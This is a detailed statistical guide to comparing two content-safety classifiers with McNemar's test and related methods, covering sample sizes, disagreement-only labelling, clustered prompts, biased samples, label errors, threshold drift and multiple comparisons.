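Suzuki proposes the conditional relative odds ratio for evaluators who want one number that covers both sensitivity and specificity but doesn't depend on the mix of harmful and benign prompts. In the invented example, B alone catches 20 harmful prompts and A alone catches 10, a ratio of 2. B alone wrongly flags 30 benign prompts and A alone wrongly flags 22, a ratio of 1.36. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1.47, and a value above 1 favours B. The variance of its logarithm is the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts, which gives a 95% interval from 0.57 to 3.7. The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with either classifier being better.

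Doubling the number of benign prompts would, on average, leave this ratio unchanged. But you can't tell from a single number whether sensitivity or specificity improved. Suzuki notes that a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has the same odds ratio, 81, as one with 99% sensitivity and 45% specificity. Few platforms would rate two such classifiers equally, since the first would wrongly flag 10% of benign posts and the second 55%. The ratio is also undefined if a count in a denominator is zero, as it is for Mamba-GPU and PromptGuard.

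### Allowing for two tests

Testing sensitivity and specificity separately increases the risk of getting a significant result by chance. The two tests are independent because one uses only the harmful items and the other only the benign items. If the classifiers are equally good on both measures, and each test has a 5% risk of a significant result by chance, the risk of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

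*Estimation and hypothesis test for parameters of binary diagnostic tests* (Sidaty Regad, 2020) reports simulations that confirm this and compare several remedies. The simulations, made with Roldán-Nofuentes, cover samples of 50 to 2,000 people, of whom 5% to 50% have the disease. Each scenario has 10,000 random samples.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni method, which halves the limit for each test from 0.05 to 0.025. Another is a joint test of whether both sensitivities and both specificities are equal. One version adds the two McNemar statistics:

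joint χ² = (b_H − c_H)² / (b_H + c_H) + (b_N − c_N)² / (b_N + c_N)

This sum exceeds 5.99 by chance about 5% of the time, while a single statistic exceeds 3.84 that often. The table shows how often each method reported at least one false difference when both tests had 90% sensitivity and specificity and a quarter of the people had the disease.

| People in the sample | Two tests at 5% | Two tests with Bonferroni | Joint test |
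|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 8.5% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 1,000 | 9.6% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| 2,000 | 9.4% | 5.0% | 4.9% |

With 100 people, all the rates are low because there are too few discordant results for any method to report a difference often. In larger samples, two unadjusted tests produce nearly twice as many false alarms as intended, and both remedies bring the rate back to about 5%.

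Whether sensitivity and specificity are tested separately or jointly can change the conclusion. Sidaty Regad gives the example of 548 men who had two heart examinations, an ultrasound under stress and a scan of blood flow. Among the 212 men with coronary artery disease, only the ultrasound was right for 17 and only the scan for 7. McNemar's test on these men gives a p-value of 0.041, so the ultrasound appears more sensitive. Among the 336 without the disease, the corresponding counts were 11 and 10. The joint test gives a p-value of 0.12, and 0.041 is above the Bonferroni-corrected limit, so neither approach finds a significant difference.

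Roldán-Nofuentes built rules from these simulations into the *Compbdt* program. If the sample has at most 100 people and at most 10% have the disease, the program tests sensitivity and specificity individually with an adjustment. Otherwise it starts with a joint test, and tests the two measures individually only if the joint result is significant. In an example with 871 patients, the joint test finds a highly significant difference between an exercise test and a history of chest pain. The individual tests then show that the difference is in sensitivity, which is 8.6 percentage points higher for chest-pain history (95% interval 5.2 to 11.9). Among patients with the disease, 81 were identified only by chest-pain history and 29 only by the exercise test. The specificities differ by less than one percentage point.

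For the individual tests in these medium-sized and large samples, the rules are less convincing. For samples of 100 to 1,000 people, the recommendation is McNemar's test with the continuity correction, at 5% for each measure. In the simulations this usually kept the overall false-positive rate near or below 5%, but only because the correction makes each test too strict, which happens to offset the lack of adjustment for running two tests. In samples of 2,000 the offset was too small, and the rate was between 7% and 8% in most of the tabulated scenarios. It is simpler to use the mid-p version and adjust for two tests directly.

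The Holm method corrects for testing both sensitivity and specificity with less loss of power than Bonferroni. The evaluator compares the smaller p-value with 0.025 and, if it is significant, compares the larger one with 0.05. With p-values of 0.01 and 0.04, both differences are significant under Holm, but only the first is significant under Bonferroni.

The joint test can detect a difference more often than separate tests when both sensitivity and specificity differ. In one scenario with 300 people, two medical tests differed by 5 percentage points on both measures. The joint test found a difference in 68% of samples, compared with 59% for separate McNemar tests with a Bonferroni correction. However, in every scenario for which Sidaty Regad tabulates power, one medical test was better on both measures, so these results don't show how the methods compare when only one measure differs.

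A more basic limitation for a platform is that the joint test doesn't show which classifier is better. Squaring the differences removes their direction, so a classifier that is better on one measure and worse on the other can get the same result as one that is better on both. For Mamba-GPU and PromptGuard, the joint statistic of 136 is overwhelming evidence that they differ but doesn't help to choose between them. A platform still needs the separate results and their confidence intervals.

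Whether to adjust the significance limits depends on what counts as success. If the platform would call B better after a significant gain on either measure, it has two chances to make a false claim and should use Holm's correction. If it requires a significant gain on both measures, it can test each at 5% without adjustment. When B is actually no better on one of them, the platform can make a false claim only if the test of that measure wrongly finds a gain, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (2021) combines the hypotheses about sensitivity and specificity in this way, using the intersection-union principle.

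The same reasoning applies if the platform requires B to be more sensitive and to lose no more than a fixed amount of specificity. Under this requirement, PromptGuard could not replace Mamba-GPU unless the platform accepted a 58-point loss in specificity.

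## How many samples must be labelled?

To have a good chance of detecting a 3-point gain in sensitivity, an evaluator needs about 400 harmful items if the classifiers disagree on 5% of them, and about 1,700 if they disagree on 20%. Far fewer items need labels, because an item on which A and B give the same verdict can't count towards b or c.

### Counting discordant items

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real difference of a stated size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For McNemar's test, power depends on the number of discordant items and on how unevenly they split, not on the total number of items.

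Let q be the long-run share of discordant items that favour the better classifier, which we take to be B. Among n discordant items, c then has a mean of nq and a standard deviation of √(nq(1 − q)). For a significant result at the 5% level, c has to exceed n/2 by about 1.96 × √n/2. For this to happen 80% of the time, the mean of c has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations higher. Solving for n gives:

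n ≈ [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))]² / (q − 0.5)²

| Share favouring the better classifier (q) | Typical split | Discordant items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3 to 2 | 194 |
| 0.67 | 2 to 1 | 69 |
| 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 20 |

In the invented example with 1,000 prompts, 30 of the 200 harmful prompts (15%) were discordant. If B's true advantage is 2 to 1, a test with 30 discordant prompts will detect it only 43% of the time. At the same rate of discordance, getting 69 discordant prompts would take about 460 harmful prompts.

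### From discordant items to harmful items

An evaluator usually starts from a gap in sensitivity that would matter, not from q. If the gap is g and the classifiers disagree on a share d of the harmful items, B alone is right on (d + g)/2 of them and A alone on (d − g)/2. Therefore q = 1/2 + g/(2d), and dividing the number of discordant items by d gives the number of harmful items. For a 3-point gap:

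| Disagreement on harmful items | q | Discordant items needed | Harmful items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 20 | 400 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 85 | 850 |
| 20% | 0.575 | 347 | 1,735 |

This calculation uses a normal approximation and assumes that the sample contains the expected number of discordant items, when it may contain fewer. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* uses a formula that works directly from the total number of items:

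items needed ≈ 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

The formula gives about 430 harmful items for 5% disagreement between the classifiers and about 1,740 for 20%. The paper checked the formula on three pairs of language models by repeatedly drawing samples of the recommended size from their real results. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples. An evaluator who uses the stricter exact or continuity-corrected version of the test needs a somewhat larger sample.

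Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many samples. At 5% disagreement, detecting a 1.5-point gain takes about 1,700 harmful items. The benign items need a separate calculation, which often gives a larger number because the differences that matter are smaller. In the invented example, the classifiers disagree on 6.5% of benign prompts, and B's specificity is 1 point lower than A's. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 5,100 benign prompts, but the example has only 800.

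Many standard sample-size programs assume two separate groups and report the number needed in each. Multiplying this number by 1 − ρ to adjust for pairing, where ρ is the correlation between the two classifiers' results, can make the sample too small. *Resolution Diagnostics* shows that for small gaps in accuracy, this shortcut gives about half the correct number with G\*Power and with R's *pwr* package. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 items instead of 1,028.

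The disagreement rate on harmful items is the hardest input to obtain. The overall rate on unlabelled traffic is a poor substitute, because most of that traffic is benign and classifiers often disagree much more on harmful items. A small labelled pilot sample gives a better estimate. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that such estimates can carry over well. Models' agreement rates on one set of reading-comprehension questions had a correlation of 0.99 with their rates on another set from the same source.

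### What happens when the sample is too small

Card and colleagues estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing language-processing system that McNemar's test would detect 80% of the time on each of several widely used test sets. They compared each estimate with the average improvement that papers had claimed.

| Test set | Items | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
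| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |

The researchers estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons they collected had adequate power. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set, so the researchers had to use other systems' results to predict how often each pair of systems agreed.

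Test sets are still sometimes too small to separate the systems they compare. *Resolution Diagnostics* examined 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard of language models and found that in 11 of them the test set was too small to reliably detect a gap of the size shown. These included all seven comparisons with gaps of 2 points or less and none with gaps above 5 points. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 test items. Its top five systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of items. Even at that low rate of disagreement, the benchmark can reliably separate only systems at least 3.6 points apart at a strict 1% significance level. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points.

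*PolyRoute* uses a rule of thumb that is easy to adapt. At the 5% significance level, the smallest gap that a test detects 80% of the time is about 2.8 × √(d/n), where d is the proportion of items on which the classifiers disagree and n is now the total number of items. In the invented example, with 200 harmful prompts and 15% disagreement, B would need to be about 7.7 points more sensitive than A for the evaluation to detect the difference this reliably.

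Small samples also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 30 discordant prompts out of 200, B's lead becomes significant only at 21 to 9, a gap of 12 prompts, or 6 points. If B's true lead is 5 points, every significant result in B's favour with that many discordant prompts overstates it. Card and colleagues also advise against using the observed gap to calculate the power of the test that produced it. The gap used for planning should be the smallest one that would change the decision.

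Companies that skip the test and accept any positive result do even worse. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, simulated many model updates on existing datasets, each time choosing the best of several candidates and then checking it on held-out data. Between 38% and 64% of accepted updates brought no real improvement when the apparent gain was half a point or less, compared with at most 4% when it was above 2 points. Some of these failures occur because choosing the best of several candidates on the same data inflates the apparent gain, whatever the sample size.

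### Labelling only the disagreements

When two flag-or-pass classifiers give the same verdict on a prompt, they are both right or both wrong, so the prompt's label does not affect McNemar's test. The evaluator can therefore run both classifiers on unlabelled prompts and have people label only those on which the verdicts differ. A prompt that only A flags counts towards b_H if it is harmful and c_N if it is benign, and one that only B flags counts towards c_H if harmful and b_N if benign.

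In the invented example, the classifiers disagree on 82 prompts. Labelling only these gives the same b, c and p-values as labelling all 1,000. Kübler and colleagues prove that removing the items on which two models agree does not change the test's power, because the gap between the models grows proportionally and exactly offsets the smaller sample.

These 82 labels aren't enough to calculate the gap in percentage points. B catches ten more harmful prompts than A, which is a 5-point gain because the sample contains 200 harmful prompts. An evaluator who has labelled only the disagreements doesn't know that total.

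#### The medical precedent

Doctors face the same problem when the reference procedure is a biopsy. In 1987, Schatzkin, Connor and Taylor described a way to compare a new screening test with an old one when it isn't feasible to perform the reference procedure on everyone. Everyone takes both tests, but only people who test positive on at least one get the reference procedure. The researchers showed that McNemar's test still works with these results. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021) explain in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* that such designs are common because most reference procedures are invasive and expensive, and people with a negative result are unlikely to have the disease.

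This design requires more labels than labelling only the disagreements, because it also covers the items that both classifiers flag. In return, it gives the ratio of the two sensitivities, because their shared denominator, the unknown number of harmful items, cancels.

| What people label in the 1,000 prompts | Labels | What becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Only the disagreements | 82 | b and c for harmful and benign prompts, and both p-values |
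| Everything that A or B flags | 250 | Also the ratio of sensitivities (170/160 = 1.06) and of false-alarm rates (48/40 = 1.20) |
| Everything | 1,000 | Also each sensitivity and specificity, and the 20 harmful prompts that both miss |

A ratio of 1.06 can come from very different sensitivities. A and B together catch 180 harmful prompts. If they both miss another 20, their sensitivities are 80% and 85%. If they both miss another 200, the sensitivities are 42% and 45%. b_H, c_H, the p-value and the ratio are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who labels only flagged prompts could replace one poor classifier with another without knowing it.

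Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, suggest another useful figure for this design, the number of extra false alarms for each extra case the new test finds. In the example, B raises 8 more false alarms than A and catches 10 more harmful prompts, so the figure is 0.8. This ratio depends heavily on how common harmful prompts are. They make up 20% of the sample, but if they made up only 1% of a platform's prompts, the same two classifiers would produce about 20 extra false alarms for each extra catch.

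#### Updating a deployed model

Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, evaluated an update to a neural network that checks recordings from implanted heart monitors for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The old and new versions disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings. Experts labelled only those 307, which reduced the number of recordings to label by 93%.

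The researchers also wanted the new version's sensitivity and specificity, which can't be calculated from the disagreements alone. Using assumptions from an earlier study about the old version's accuracy and the share of recordings with fibrillation, they estimated the new version's specificity at 87.5%. On a second set of 1,372 recordings, all labelled, its specificity was 88.9%, which seems to confirm the method.

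The estimated improvement was less accurate. The researchers had assumed a specificity of 72.7% for the old version, but it scored 81.4% on the second set. The measured gain was therefore 7.5 points, about half the 14.8 points the method had implied. The second set came from different patients, which may explain some of this. But the assumptions don't fit the first set either. They imply that the old version would have reported fibrillation in about 3,065 of the recordings, but it did so in only 2,912. An evaluator who relies on earlier accuracy figures can make the same check without labelling any samples.

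*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) avoids such assumptions by estimating only the difference in accuracy between the old and new models. Both models first run on unlabelled traffic. Their accuracies can't differ by more than their disagreement rate, so if they clearly disagree on less than 1% of items, the update can't have lowered accuracy by more than 1 point, and nobody needs to label anything. If they disagree more often, people label a random selection of the disagreements until the result is clear. The calculation accounts for repeated checking, so the operator can stop at any point.

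Balachandran tested this on 785 pairs of old and new models for classifying text, documents and images. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the checks on acceptable updates needed no labels. Where the disagreement rate was too high for that, the median check needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when labelling traffic at random. The saving grows as disagreements become rarer. For a given gap, the number of items needed is roughly proportional to the disagreement rate d, and only a fraction d of those items needs labels, so the number of labels is roughly proportional to d².

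The stage without labels is much less useful for harmful content, because it limits only the loss of accuracy, and sensitivity can fall much further. Suppose 1% of posts are harmful and two classifiers disagree on 0.5% of all posts. Their accuracies differ by at most half a percentage point, but if all the disagreements are on harmful posts, the new classifier could miss half of the harmful posts that the old one caught. A platform therefore has to label the disagreements, however few there are. Most of the harmless updates in Balachandran's tests were also minor, such as retraining with a new random seed, and typically changed no more than 0.05% of verdicts. A classifier from another developer will usually change many more.

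### When harm is rare

If one production item in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample has to contain about 400,000 items to include 400 harmful ones. At 20% disagreement, the evaluator needs about 1,700 harmful items, and therefore a sample of about 1.7 million. The evaluator may be able to afford to run two classifiers on that many items, but can rarely afford to have people label them all.

Labelling only the items on which the classifiers disagree makes the smaller of these samples manageable. Among 400,000 items, classifiers that disagree on 5% of harmful items and 1% of benign ones would disagree on about 20 harmful items and 4,000 benign ones. People would then label about 4,000 items, nearly all of them benign, instead of 400,000. The sample has to come from all traffic, because a sample drawn from A's flags would leave out everything that only B catches.

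The evaluator can reduce the work further by labelling the more suspicious disagreements at a higher rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system of this kind for estimating how much of what users see breaks a platform's rules. Existing safety models give each item a risk score, and items with higher scores are more likely to be reviewed. The score does not affect the label. Each selected item counts as 1/p items, where p was its chance of selection, to correct for over-sampling risky items. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) develops a more general method that adjusts the selection as labels come in.

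Suppose 400 of the 4,000 disagreements have high risk scores. The evaluator labels all 400 and a random tenth of the other 3,600, or 760 items in total. Among the high-scoring items, B alone catches 12 harmful items and A alone catches 4. Among the 360 labelled items with lower scores, only one is harmful, and B alone catches it. That item had a one-in-ten chance of being selected, so it counts as ten, and the estimates are c_H = 12 + 10 = 22 and b_H = 4.

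With these estimates, the denominator of the test statistic should be the sum of the squared weights of the labelled discordant items, here 16 × 1² + 1 × 10² = 116. The statistic is then 18²/116 = 2.8, with a p-value of about 0.09. The usual formula would give 18²/26 = 12.5 and a p-value of 0.0004, which is wrong here because ten of B's 22 estimated catches come from a single labelled item, and another random tenth might have contained no such item, or two. When every weight is 1, the sum of squared weights is b + c, and the formula is the same as McNemar's.

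The evaluator therefore has to record each item's chance of selection and keep it from becoming too small, since a single item with a weight of 100 could dominate the result. Balachandran's procedure sets a minimum chance and requires the evaluator to fix each item's chance without knowing the correct label. If staff add items because the outcome already looks bad, for example after a user complains, the weights no longer correct for the selection.

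None of this finds the harm that both classifiers miss. If they both miss 40 of the 400 harmful items, those 40 are among more than 395,000 items that both pass, so a random sample of 10,000 of those items would contain about one on average. Sampling by risk score can find more, but only if the score comes from a model that doesn't miss the same kinds of harm as A and B.

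## What can make the result misleading?

The p-value from McNemar's test is valid only if the items are independent of one another and nobody has used them to tune or choose a classifier. Even a valid p-value can support the wrong conclusion if the items don't represent the platform's traffic, if their labels are wrong, or if the two classifiers are meant for different tasks. Most of these problems can't be detected from the counts b and c, so the evaluator has to know where the samples and labels came from.

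### Related items

McNemar's test assumes that discordant items are independent. Safety test sets often break this assumption because they contain many prompts written from one template, translations of the same prompts, or every turn of a conversation. If B recognises a template and A doesn't, B may be right and A wrong on every prompt made from it. The test would then count fifty such prompts as fifty independent results, although they provide closer to one result's worth of evidence.

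Near-identical prompts can lower the p-value without adding new information. Suppose a test set contains ten near-identical copies of each of the 200 harmful prompts in the invented example, and each classifier gives all ten copies the same verdict. Then b_H rises from 10 to 100, c_H from 20 to 200, and McNemar's statistic from 3.33 to 33.3. The p-value falls from 0.068 to 0.000000008.

Variants of a prompt are usually less alike than that. Give each item a score of +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise. If every group has m items and the scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the statistic is too large by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of ten, a test at the 5% level then has these false-positive rates:

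| Correlation within groups | Statistic too large by | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 31% |
| 1 (identical copies) | 10 | 54% |

Statisticians call such groups clusters and have adapted McNemar's test to them. *Adjustment to the McNemar's Test for the Analysis of Clustered Matched-Pair Data* (McCarthy, 2007) compares two scans, PET and SPECT, on 51 healthy glands in 21 patients. SPECT alone was right on seven glands and PET alone on one, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.034. But four of those seven glands came from two patients. Two tests that allow for clustering, by Nancy Obuchowski and Valerie Durkalski, give p-values of 0.090 and 0.128.

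Durkalski's test is simple enough to calculate by hand. If cluster k has n_k items, of which only A gets b_k right and only B gets c_k right, the statistic is:

χ² = [Σ (c_k − b_k)/n_k]² / Σ [(c_k − b_k)/n_k]²

Each cluster contributes a single score between −1 and +1. When every cluster has one item, the formula reduces to McNemar's. The formula gives 3.33 again for the ten identical copies. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* uses this test to compare patients' answers with their relatives' because each patient-relative pair answered several questions.

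Durkalski's test gives every cluster the same weight, while Obuchowski's does not divide by n_k, so large clusters count for more. Yang, Sun and Hardin (2010), in *A note on the tests for clustered matched‐pair binary data*, used simulations to compare both tests with their own modified version of Obuchowski's. They recommend the modified version when all clusters are the same size or when there are at least 50 clusters, and Durkalski's when there are fewer than 50 clusters of varying size. The R package *clust.bin.pair*, available on CRAN, runs all three tests.

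The evaluator still has to decide what counts as a cluster. Some jailbreak test sets combine every template with every harmful request, so clustering by template alone would ignore that prompts sharing a request can also be related. No formula can make up for having few clusters. With a thousand prompts from ten templates, Durkalski's statistic cannot exceed 10, and adding another thousand prompts from the same templates would not raise that limit. Writing more templates is therefore more useful than writing more prompts from each.

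### Samples that depend on classifier A

A platform usually has plenty of labelled posts that classifier A flagged, because reviewers have already checked them. A sample of only these posts leaves out the harmful posts that classifier A missed. In the invented example, classifier A flags 160 harmful prompts and 40 benign ones. The table shows how the discordant counts change when the evaluator uses or labels only part of the 1,000 prompts.

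| Sample | Harmful: only A right | Harmful: only B right | Benign: only A right | Benign: only B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 prompts | 10 | 20 | 30 | 22 |
| Only prompts that A flagged | 10 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Only prompts that A passed | 0 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| All prompts, with everything A passed labelled benign | 10 | 0 | 50 | 22 |

In the second row, A appears significantly more sensitive (p = 0.002) and B significantly more specific (p = 0.0000005). In the full sample, both differences are reversed. The p-values in the second row are meaningless because, among the prompts A flags, A is right on every harmful one and wrong on every benign one, whatever B's output.

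Using complaints as test samples produces the opposite error. Users report harmful posts that A let through and appeal when it removes harmless ones, so A is wrong on every valid complaint. Even a program that flagged posts at random would beat A on both measures on a test set of these complaints. Prompts that people wrote to fool one classifier are unfair to it for the same reason.

The last row of the table shows a mistake that is easier to overlook. The evaluator uses all the prompts but treats those that A passed, which nobody reviewed, as benign. The 20 harmful prompts that only B catches then count as B's false alarms. B appears significantly worse on both measures, although it is the more sensitive classifier in this sample.

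To avoid these errors, the evaluator has to draw the sample from all traffic and label the disagreements, including items that A passed.

### Wrong and contested labels

A wrong label on a discordant item moves the item to the other table and reverses which classifier counts as correct on it. For example, if a reviewer labels a benign post harmful and only B flags it, B's false alarm is counted as a catch, in c_H instead of b_N.

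Such errors can create a significant difference when harm is rare, even if reviewers make them at random. Suppose A and B disagree on 20 harmful posts, each catching ten that the other misses, and on 4,000 benign posts, where B wrongly flags 3,000 and A the other 1,000. If reviewers mislabel 1% of the benign posts as harmful, about 30 of B's false alarms and 10 of A's will count as catches. The counts become b_H = 20 and c_H = 40, with a p-value of 0.01, so B appears more sensitive only because it wrongly flags more benign posts.

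Checking for label errors takes little work, because only the samples on which the classifiers disagree need checking. A second person can label them without seeing the first label or which classifier flagged each sample. The evaluator can also work out how many label errors would change the conclusion. In the earlier sample of 500 harmful prompts with b_H = 5 and c_H = 20, the difference in sensitivity stays significant unless at least seven of the 20 prompts that only B flagged were really benign.

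Other labels are contested rather than wrong. In the disputes over rudeness on Bluesky, for example, two researchers often disagreed about which verdict was better. For these posts, the evaluator can run the test once with a strict reading of the policy and once with a lenient one. If the two readings favour different classifiers, the platform has to clarify its policy before it can say which classifier is more accurate.

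#### Test sets that suit one classifier

A test set may also favor one classifier by defining harm the way that classifier was trained to. *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) compares a small classifier called Semalith with Llama Guard 3, and which one looks better depends on the benchmark. Semalith mainly targets prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a chatbot disregard its instructions. On 1,501 such prompts from the HackaPrompt collection, Semalith caught 99.5% and Llama Guard 3 caught 8.4%. On WildGuardMix, a benchmark of general harm, Semalith's F1 score was 0.29 and Llama Guard 3's was 0.75.

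The rule for turning a classifier's output into flags can favour one of the two classifiers. Semalith sorts prompts into 22 categories, 11 of which cover financial topics such as card services. Addagada at first counted every category except "benign" as a flag, so a harmless question about a bank card counted as a false positive. Counting the financial categories as passes cut the false-positive rate of an early version by 24% on average and raised its F1 score on the ToxicChat benchmark by 10.5 points, without retraining.

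Test items may also appear in a classifier's training data. Semalith wrongly flagged none of the 208 harmless prompts in a benchmark about AI agents. Addagada puts the overlap between that benchmark and the training data at 0.22%, which is 169 matching rows out of 76,204 training rows. If each of the 169 rows matches a different test prompt, about four fifths of the benchmark was in the training data, and the perfect score is weak evidence of how Semalith would handle new prompts.

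A platform can avoid most of these problems by sampling its own recent traffic and labelling it under its own policy. Recent posts are also less likely to be in either classifier's training data.

### Thresholds

Evaluators often set B's threshold so that both classifiers flag the same share of benign items, and then compare their sensitivities. If they do this on the test samples, b_N always equals c_N, so the test of specificity gives a p-value of 1. The two rates may also differ on new items. A threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 benign prompts depends on the ten highest scores, and the rate on new prompts could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to 0.7% to 1.3%.

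The evaluator should set thresholds on separate samples and fix them before the test. Each sample must go to the same side of the split as its near-duplicates, or the test samples will repeat items that helped set the threshold.

The comparison can mislead if B's threshold is tuned more carefully than A's. In clinical tests by Sunaryono, the existing model kept a default threshold of 0.5, while candidates could use thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. The updates that passed the study's proposed acceptance rule raised the number of flagged patients from 98 to 386 per 1,000, and Sunaryono attributes part of the improvement to replacing an unsuitable threshold. A platform that adjusts only B's threshold may buy a new classifier when it could have adjusted A's threshold instead.

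#### Updates that shift the scores

A threshold can also stop working when a developer updates the model the scores depend on. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of the text. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probe or threshold.

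They report 18 cases from 16 public updates. In the first nine cases, most of which replaced a base model with a version trained to follow instructions, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight. In the other nine, most of which updated a model that already followed instructions, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The prompt format also differed between the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the contrast.

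The largest change came from an update to Mistral 7B:

| Mistral 7B probe | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 39.6% |
| After the update, old threshold | 15.1% | 79.1% |
| After the update, new threshold | about 1% | 35.1% |

At the original false-positive rate, the probe's sensitivity fell slightly after the update, but an evaluator who tested only the harmful prompts would conclude that the update had doubled it. In the one case where flags became much rarer, sensitivity dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%.

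The area under the ROC curve, the usual measure of how well scores separate harmful from benign items, did not reveal any of this. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one. It never changed by more than 0.006, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution and 1% of them exceed the threshold, which puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If every score rises by one standard deviation, the order stays the same, but about 9% of benign prompts now exceed the threshold. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread of the benign scores explained most of the shifts in the false-positive rate.

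The platform can correct the threshold without new labels by running the updated system on stored benign prompts and setting the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. In the first nine cases, this brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target.

Updating a classifier can shift its scores and change the list of harms it covers. Shire and Kim left successive versions of Llama Guard out of their main comparisons because Meta had changed the list of harms along with the model. An update to the chatbot being guarded would not affect a classifier that reads only text. An evaluator should record the version and threshold of both classifiers, and repeat the comparison if any of these change.

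### Choosing the best of many candidates

A developer may try 20 candidates on the test samples and present the best one as classifier B. On the 200 harmful prompts, a candidate's lead over A has a standard error of about 2.7 points. If all 20 are exactly as sensitive as A and their leads vary independently, the best will lead by about 5 points on average by chance alone, which is B's lead in the invented example. In practice the leads tend to rise and fall together, because every candidate is compared with A. With a correlation of one half between leads, the best would still lead by about 3.6 points on average.

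McNemar's test assumes that the evaluator chose both classifiers before seeing the results, so it can be misleading if the evaluator chose one because it did well on the same samples. Across the five collections of datasets that Sunaryono used, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates that beat the current model on the data used to choose them brought no improvement on fresh data.

Sunaryono's proposed acceptance rule, BRIDGE, chooses a candidate and tests it on separate data. It splits the labelled data into three parts, picks the best candidate on two of them and scores it on the third, repeating this until each part has been used once for scoring. It then pools the three sets of results and resamples them 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies. It accepts an update only if the gain exceeds half a point in at least 95% of the resamples. After accepting, it chooses the final candidate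 again using all three parts.

With this rule, at most 1.7% of accepted updates brought no improvement, but the rule also rejected useful updates. BRIDGE kept only 34% to 80% of the updates that really improved the score by more than half a point and that a rule accepting any gain would have let through.

McNemar's test was a poor substitute when it used the same data that had been used to choose the candidate. On 11 new real datasets, 12.0% of the updates it accepted were not improvements, compared with 19.1% when accepting any gain. On synthetic data, the rates were 34.8% for McNemar's test and 20.7% for accepting any gain. This comparison is somewhat unfair to McNemar's test, which compares accuracy, because the study judged updates by a version of F1. When the test used separate data for choosing and judging, its rates fell only to 8.9% and 26.0%, so reusing the data explained only part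 of the problem.

The data were tables of measurements, medical and survey records, and synthetic examples, with no harmful content. Most candidates were new thresholds or mixtures of simple models, so the rates may be quite different for finished classifiers from different developers. The principle still applies. A platform with enough labels can follow it without BRIDGE by choosing B on one sample and running McNemar's test once on another. Setting data aside in this way worked well in Sunaryono's tests, where at most 3.2% of accepted updates were no improvement, though BRIDGE accepted up to 1.9 times as many updates from the same data.

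### Several classifiers, categories or test sets

When a platform compares more than two classifiers on the same items, Cochran's Q tests whether they could all be equally accurate. If there are k classifiers, C_j is the number of items that classifier j gets right, T is the sum of these numbers, and R_i is the number of classifiers that are right on item i:

Q = (k − 1) × (k × Σ C_j² − T²) / Σ R_i(k − R_i)

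Items that all the classifiers get right, or all get wrong, add nothing to the denominator of Cochran's Q. For two classifiers, the formula reduces to McNemar's. In large samples, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom if the k classifiers are equally accurate.

Suppose a third classifier, D, catches 175 of the 200 harmful prompts, while A catches 160 and B 170, and the three disagree on 45 prompts. Q is then 7.8, with a p-value of 0.02. At least one classifier differs from the others, but Q doesn't show which one, so the evaluator goes on to test the pairs:

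| Pair | Only the first right | Only the second right | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 9 | 24 | 0.009 |
| A and B | 10 | 20 | 0.068 |
| B and D | 11 | 16 | 0.34 |

With three tests, the limits in Holm's correction are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, starting from the smallest p-value. Here 0.009 is below its limit but 0.068 isn't, so the only significant difference is between A and D. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* plans the same sequence of tests for five language models that answered the same 100 items about orthodontics. Five models form ten pairs, but a platform that only wants to know whether any of four candidates beats A needs four tests, and so a milder correction.

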